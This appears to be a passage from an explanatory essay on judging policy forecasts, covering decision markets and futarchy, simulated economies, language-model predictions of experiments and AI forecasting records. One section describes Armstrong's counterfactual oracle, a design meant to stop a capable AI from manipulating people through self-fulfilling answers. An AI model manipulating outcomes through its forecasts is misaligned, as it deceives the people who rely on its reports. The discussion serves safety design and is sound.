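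Othman and Sandholm found payment rules of this kind, and Chen and colleagues extended them to a broad range of goals. Under these rules, the city can adopt the recommended program every time, but the forecast for A doesn't affect the adviser's pay as long as it stays below B's 60 percent. The adviser could put A at 59 percent, making B look 1 point better, or at zero, making B look 60 points better. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* summarizes a 2020 result by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer as showing that when forecasts drive the decision, payments can elicit only the expected value of the recommended action.

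A government could therefore choose the best policy every year and never have a trustworthy estimate of how much better it was than the alternative. An outside auditor would need the forecast for A as the missing counterfactual, but the adviser has no reason to make that forecast accurate.

### Do market prices measure causes?

Hanson has proposed futarchy, or government by decision markets. Voters would choose the goals, such as raising a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders in the markets expected to achieve them. The proposal set off an argument in 2025 about whether such markets measure the effects of policies at all.

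The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that decision market prices don't reliably show what a decision would cause. Suppose traders bet on Tesla's share price in two markets, one that applies if the board fires Elon Musk and one that applies if it keeps him. Traders may think a new chief executive would do slightly better, but they may also have heard that the chair of the board hates Musk enough to damage the company. A firing would suggest that the rumor is true, so the price in the firing market would be lower even though firing Musk would help. That price reflects both the effect of the firing and what the firing would reveal about the chair. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post that Dynomight credits, had already made the general point.

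Letting the market decide removes the bias that comes from the chair's motives, but some bias remains. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. Traders bet on both coins, somebody flips the one with the higher price, and contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads. Traders get their money back on the other coin.

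In a later version of the example, the market is as likely each day to close as to reveal the truth about B. In 200 typical runs, the truth comes out first in 100. The 59 always-heads coins get flipped and pay, while traders get refunds on the 41 bad ones. In the other 100 runs, the market closes first. If B has the higher price, all 100 coins get flipped and 59 pay. That makes 118 wins in 159 flips, so a contract on B is worth about 74 cents. A contract on A is worth only 60 cents, so the market picks B, the worse coin, whenever it closes before the truth comes out.

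Bolton Bailey tried a simpler version on Manifold, a forecasting site, in which everyone learned the truth about coin B a day before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders bid coin B up to 90 percent. The article calls the setup contrived because it needs known odds and a scheduled revelation. It also describes a later test in which a market chose moves in rock paper scissors against a human opponent and won 4–3, though a player choosing at random would also win about half the time.

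In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the prices in both coin examples were badly biased, and blamed new information that arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. Hanson proposed using the price just before the decision and letting people with inside information trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organization can hold a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as a third option. In the coin example, if traders knew the market would decide immediately, they would price B at 59 cents, and A would win.

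Hanson has the stronger argument about whether decision markets can choose well, at least when organizers can control the timing. But the prices of rejected options can still mislead. One commenter on Dynomight's post imagined a market on cancer treatments that includes cutting off the left leg. If there is a 1 percent chance that tests will show this to be the best treatment, traders can buy the contract cheaply, knowing that they will probably get a refund and will win if the tests favor it. The market may still rank the best treatment first, but its price for amputation will overstate how well amputation would work for a typical patient.

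Both sides agree that random decisions solve the problem. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice before a decision and, on a double one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change the policy. The relevant price would come from bets that count only after a double one. Each choice would have at least a 1 in 72 chance, so the rule has full support. More recently, *Decision Selection Bias* proposed randomly rejecting about 5 percent of the changes that a market would otherwise adopt, since skipping a good change does less harm than making a bad one. But some rejections will happen because late news made a change look bad. As a reader pointed out, bets on "no change" therefore measure the effect of keeping the policy only if they count solely when the rejection was random.

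Traders might also ignore a market that is unlikely to count. A trader who pays 50 cents for a contract worth 80 would normally gain 30 cents. If the bet has only a 1 in 72 chance of standing, the expected gain falls to about 0.4 cents, or 0.8 percent, while a savings account might pay 4 percent. To address this, an organizer could run 72 markets at once, randomly choose one to count, and let traders use the same money in all of them.

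### An oracle scored only when nobody listens

A forecast can also change the outcome it describes. If an AI system that everyone trusts forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The same bank may survive if the system forecasts survival, because customers then leave their money there. Either forecast would be accurate, so scoring the system on accuracy would not reward it more for the harmless one.

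Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to deal with this, which he described with Xavier O'Rorke in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The system writes its answer, and a random device then determines whether anyone may read it. Suppose that in 1 percent of cases the answer stays sealed until the outcome is known. The operators score the system only in those cases. In the other 99 percent, they read the answer and give no score. Since the answer can earn a reward only when nobody reads it, the system scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read it.

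Suppose the oracle forecasts that 900 people in a region will need a hospital bed next month. The health ministry reads this and starts a vaccination drive, and only 600 people need a bed. The forecast may still have been right, because it described a month without the warning. If it was right, acting on it kept 300 people out of hospital. An auditor can check the oracle's accuracy on the sealed cases because they were chosen at random, much like the people in the tax agency's research audits. The sealed cases also show what happens in regions that get no warning.

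The oracle's score doesn't need a weight of 100, because the answer can't influence whether it stays sealed. However, some regions go without a useful forecast. With one national forecast a month, the ministry would wait more than eight years on average for a sealed case. With a hundred regional forecasts a month, it would get about one sealed case a month. The system must be unable to predict which answers will stay sealed, and the ministry must act in those cases as it would without the oracle.

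Armstrong meant the design to stop a very capable AI system from manipulating people through its answers, and it suits that purpose better than policy choice. The ministry would learn what happens when nobody acts on the forecast. To learn what would have happened under a different vaccination program, it would still have to try that program somewhere.

### Simulating the untried policy

Lotteries and sealed forecasts both require withholding the policy that looks best from some real place. A simulation avoids this because it can run the same economy twice, once under each policy, and produce both potential outcomes for every simulated person.

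The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020, tested income tax policies in a simulation. Simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income, while another program set the tax rates. Both learned by trial and error. The resulting tax schedule improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 percent over a leading formula from economic theory. The workers also learned to dodge tax by shifting income between periods. This improved on models with fixed behavior, which are open to the Lucas critique because they ignore how people respond to a new policy. But the researchers chose the simulated workers' preferences, so the 16 percent gain doesn't show how real workers would respond.

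Language models offered a way to base the simulated people on what real people have written. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments and asked it how various people would respond. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were unpublished when the model was trained, whose results it couldn't have memorized.

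Results since then have been more mixed. Yaoyu Chen, Yuheng Hu and Yingda Lu (2025) tested language models on 319 field experiments from economics, which measure what people do rather than what they say in a survey. The models predicted 78 percent of the findings correctly, but their accuracy varied greatly by kind of experiment. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of individual Americans from their answers to long questionnaires, then gave people and twins the same 19 new studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. A simulation can get an average right while misjudging individuals, but a government can't tell from an average who would benefit from a program.

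Even a correlation of 1 wouldn't be enough to choose a policy, because the choice depends on the size of the errors. If a simulator always predicted twice the true effect, its predictions would correlate perfectly with the results. But a city that needed a gain of 3 points to cover a program's cost would adopt one that was forecast to gain 4 and actually gained 2. Newer models will probably make smaller errors, but checking them will still be a problem.

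### What past experiments can validate

If a simulator predicted the results of 100 randomly chosen trials it had never seen, and was usually within a point, it will probably be within about a point on the next trial drawn from the same collection. An auditor can infer this from the record without knowing how the simulator works.

The claim weakens for policies unlike the ones in the collection. Suppose past trials gave poor families between $50 and $500 a month and measured school attendance. One simulator predicts that attendance rises by 1 point for every $100, however large the payment. Another predicts the same rise up to $500 and no further gain beyond that. Their records are identical because they agree about every payment tested. For a payment of $2,000, the first predicts a gain of 20 points and the second a gain of 5. More trials below $500 would not show which is right.

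Scale causes a similar problem, another case of the missing intercept. A simulator could perfectly predict the result of every trial with a few hundred families and still be wrong about a national program, because small trials leave out the national program's effects on class sizes, rents and taxes.

Researchers can test how well a simulator predicts the effects of unfamiliar policies by leaving whole categories of policy out of its development. They might develop it using trials of tutoring and school meals, then check whether it predicts the results of cash payments. Success would show that it can predict the effects of policies about that different from the ones used to develop it, but would be little evidence that it can do so for much bigger changes, such as abolishing school fees and child benefits at the same time.

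Simulations are probably most useful for deciding what to try. A government with 1,000 ideas and money for 20 trials could use a simulator to discard the least promising ideas, then run most of its trials on the remaining ideas and a few on the discarded ones. If it instead adopted the idea the simulator ranked highest everywhere, it would never discover which discarded ideas were good.

### What a forecasting record leaves out

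AI systems are now among the best forecasters of real events. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reports that they took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI system had won it before. Results in such contests are hard to fake because entrants submit their forecasts before anyone knows the outcome.

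Organizers can score a forecast only against something that happened. Suppose two systems correctly forecast a country's unemployment rate every year for twenty years, during which every town had a job program. One estimates that last year's rate would have been 6 percent without the program, and the other estimates 9 percent. If the actual rate was 5 percent, the first estimate implies that the program lowered unemployment by 1 percentage point, and the second implies 4 points. An auditor can't use the systems' records to choose between these estimates, because both records are perfect.

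A system can even forecast well using only correlations. For example, if towns with many job counselors tend to have high unemployment, it could use the number of counselors in a town to forecast unemployment accurately. But the counselors are there because people are out of work, so firing them wouldn't create jobs.

Forecasts for many towns test some of a system's assumptions about the effects of policy, provided the towns have different policies and sometimes change them for unrelated reasons. A system that mistook counselors for a cause of unemployment would make errors in these forecasts, and its score would suffer. As policies become more alike, there are fewer of these tests, and the score depends more on how well the system predicts outcomes under the one policy that every town has.
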